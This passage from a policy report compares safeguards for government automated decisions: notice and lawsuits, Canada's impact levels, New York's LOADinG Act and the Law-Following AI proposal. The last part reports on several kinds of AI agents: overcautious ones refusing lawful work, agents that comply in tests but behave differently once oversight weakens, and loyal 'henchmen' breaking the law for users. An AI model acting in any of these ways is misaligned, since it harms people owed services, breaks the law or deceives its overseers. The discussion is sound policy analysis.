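### Notice and a right to sue

People misidentified by Mobile Fortify may never learn which database produced the false match. In 2025 OMB dropped the duty to notify people, and restoring it would be a first step. From December 2027 the EU AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them.

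Police object that notice would warn a suspect. American wiretap law deals with the same problem by delaying notice. Investigators must generally tell people about a wiretap within 90 days after it ends, and a judge can postpone this for good reason. An agency could notify people about its use of AI in the same way, after a delay that would end even if the investigation led nowhere.

Notice helps people most if they can act on it. Congress could create a right to sue an agency that breaks its own AI rules, which M-25-21 expressly does not do. It would have to waive the government's immunity for such claims, and it could set minimum damages so that lawyers would take small cases. But under *TransUnion*, even a statute can't give damages to everyone whose file contains a wrong score. Wyden's bill includes a section on how people suing over surveillance can show an injury, which the plaintiffs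 in *Clapper* could not do.

The strongest objection to a right to sue over broken rules is that officials who fear lawsuits may avoid useful tools or produce excessive paperwork to protect themselves. Capping damages would limit this, as would letting agencies avoid a lawsuit by correcting the error quickly, which is also what most claimants want. The right to sue would still not cover systems that the rules exempt.

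### Canada's impact levels

Canada has had rules for automated government decisions since 2019, longer than the United States or the European Union. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making and has revised it several times. The directive covers systems that make or assist decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Unlike OMB's rules, it also covers software that follows a fixed formula, as Robodebt did.

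Before using a system, a department answers a long questionnaire about its purpose, data and effects, which produces a score and one of four impact levels:

- Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any effects are brief and reversible.
- Level II decisions have moderate effects that are likely to be short and reversible.
- Level III decisions have high impacts that are hard to reverse.
- Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are irreversible.

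The level determines the safeguards. From Level II upwards, at least one outside or independent expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have a contingency plan in case the system becomes unavailable. The department's most senior official approves Level III systems, and the Treasury Board approves Level IV systems. At every level, departments must tell people that a system will make or assist the decision, explain the result and tell them how to challenge it. Departments must also keep the right to access and test software they buy.

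The scoring rewards good preparation, which is reasonable, but the reward can remove another safeguard. A department that does well enough on questions about its safeguards gets 15% off its score. A system that scores 58 out of 100 is at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. The reduction lowers its score to about 49, which is Level II, where that requirement no longer applies.

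The directive excludes national security systems and software that a department is still testing. It doesn't bind provinces or cities, which do most of the country's policing. It originally covered only systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020.

Compliance seems to have been patchy. In April 2024 the Canadian Press reported that researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had counted 303 automated tools in the federal government, which had published only 18 impact assessments. The Treasury Board replied that many tools don't need one, because they predate the directive or don't help make decisions about people. That may explain much of the difference, but outsiders couldn't check each tool. In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, with more than 400 entries. This should make checking easier, though the Treasury Board still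 enforces the directive on other parts of its own government.

### New York's LOADinG Act

In December 2024 New York's governor signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act. Because it is a statute, a governor can't revoke it alone the way a president can revoke an OMB memo. The text she signed prohibited state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public benefits, or in ways that materially affect people's rights, safety or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's limits, be trained to use it and have the authority to change its decisions. Like Canada's directive, the Act covered software that applies fixed rules.

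Agencies had to test each system for accuracy and bias before using it and at least every two years afterwards, and stop using it if a test found discriminatory results. At least 30 days before using a system, the agency had to send the assessment to the governor and the legislature's leaders. It also had to publish the assessment, with redactions for security or privacy. The legislature would therefore have had a chance to ask questions before anyone lost a benefit, and the federal rules don't provide that chance.

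New York amended the Act in February 2025. The amending law focuses on software for employment decisions and a public inventory of state AI systems, and it appears to have removed much of the rest of the Act. The December text is therefore more useful as a model than as a guide to what New York's agencies must do now.

There is little evidence yet of how the inventory works. An audit published by the state comptroller in April 2025 found that the state's technology office and four other agencies had little guidance on AI and no specific procedures for testing its output for accuracy or bias. These findings show why New York needed a law, but the audit mostly covered the time before the Act, so it doesn't show whether the law helped. The Act also has a familiar gap in that it binds state agencies but not city police departments.

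### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

All of these proposals regulate officials, but *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating the software as well. It concerns AI agents, meaning systems that could do anything on a computer as well as a human expert can. An agent that is merely loyal to its user might break the law whenever the user would benefit and was unlikely to get caught. The paper calls such agents "AI henchmen" and compares them to a drug smuggler who obeys the speed limit only to avoid attracting the police. A law-following agent would refuse to commit the illegal act.

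The argument is strongest for government. An official who wants to open thousands of tax files illegally now needs help from other people, some of whom may refuse or tell a journalist. If AI agents did that work, the official might not need anyone else. Lawsuits also deter the state less, because immunity often protects officials and agencies from paying damages.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them any rights. Anyone who wanted to use an agent in a high-stakes setting such as government would first have to show that it follows the law. They don't expect perfect obedience to every rule. They would start with central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic duties not to injure people. They would let an agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal, since lawyers also have to act under uncertainty.

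Designing AI agents to follow the law would mostly prevent breaches of existing law. An agent instructed to issue Robodebt's notices might have refused, because the government's own lawyers had warned that the method was unlawful. But if no statute forbids scoring Americans' loyalty from purchased browsing records, a law-following agent would have no reason to refuse unless it read the Constitution as forbidding it. The proposal is therefore compatible with a contract that allows any lawful use, and would leave the same gaps open.

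Which orders a law-following AI agent would refuse also depends on who decides what is lawful. An executive order of February 2025 makes the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law authoritative for the executive branch. An agent that followed those interpretations would accept the view that buying location data isn't a search, and would refuse only what the administration admitted was illegal. An agent that relied on its own reading would let a model, and indirectly the company that trained it, overrule officials on a disputed question. The Pentagon made much the same complaint about Anthropic's limits.

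As a compromise, agents could follow court rulings and clear statutes, and send doubtful cases to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general. An official who wanted to go ahead would then have to leave a record. That would help accountability even if the inspector sided with the official, but it would be of little use in a field where no court had ruled.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, also doubts that developers can build lasting legal compliance into agents, since a system might obey the law in tests but behave differently once oversight weakens. If so, requiring proof of compliance before deployment would give false confidence. An overcautious agent could also refuse lawful work, as Claude refused some of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's prompts. Such refusals can hurt people, just as illegal searches can, for example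 by delaying disaster payments.

Law-following AI is still mainly a research programme. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records discussions among more than forty scholars but does not report a consensus.

### Costs and detours

Independent checks take staff and time. If an outside reviewer spent two weeks on each of the 445 high-impact uses in the federal inventory, the first round would occupy about 19 people for a year. Delay is probably the bigger problem. The risk score in the child-protection trial seems to have prevented some injuries to children, so waiting a year for approval of a good tool would also harm people. The paperwork would be hardest on small agencies, and small vendors might stop bidding for contracts that require extensive testing and records.

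Agencies can also complete the paperwork for a safeguard without putting the safeguard in place. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that federal AI rules had required. Adding duties without anyone to check them would mainly produce more incomplete paperwork.

If one route is closed, agencies may also take another. An agency that can't buy location data can ask a local force that still can. A strict test for machine learning makes a fixed formula more attractive, but Canada and New York avoided this problem by defining the systems they cover by their role in decisions, regardless of technology. Lawmakers who wrote a rule for each route would have to keep adding more, so they would do better to attach duties to the decision about a person where possible.

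None of the proposals here deals with late start dates. The EU could close that loophole by requiring systems launched shortly before a deadline to comply when it arrives. The table shows how far each proposal would reach if agencies followed it.

| Loophole or missing safeguard | Purchased-data bills | Narrower security exemptions with independent approval | Outside approval of waivers | Named safe state and stop authority | Notice and a right to sue | Law-following AI |
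|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap: buying data without a warrant | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gap: borrowing another force's search | Partly | No | No | No | No | Only if the search is illegal |
| Exemption for national security | Purchases only | Yes | No | No | No | Only for illegal acts |
| Late start dates | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Deciding that a tool isn't high-impact, or is a pilot | No | No | Only if the rule covers these decisions | No | Partly | No |
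| Waivers | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Contracts for any lawful use | Partly, by making fewer uses lawful | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| No fail-safe, or nobody who may stop the system | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewers who miss errors | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Breaches that nobody notices | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes, if it works |
| No remedy for the person harmed | No | No | No | No | Yes, after concrete harm | No |
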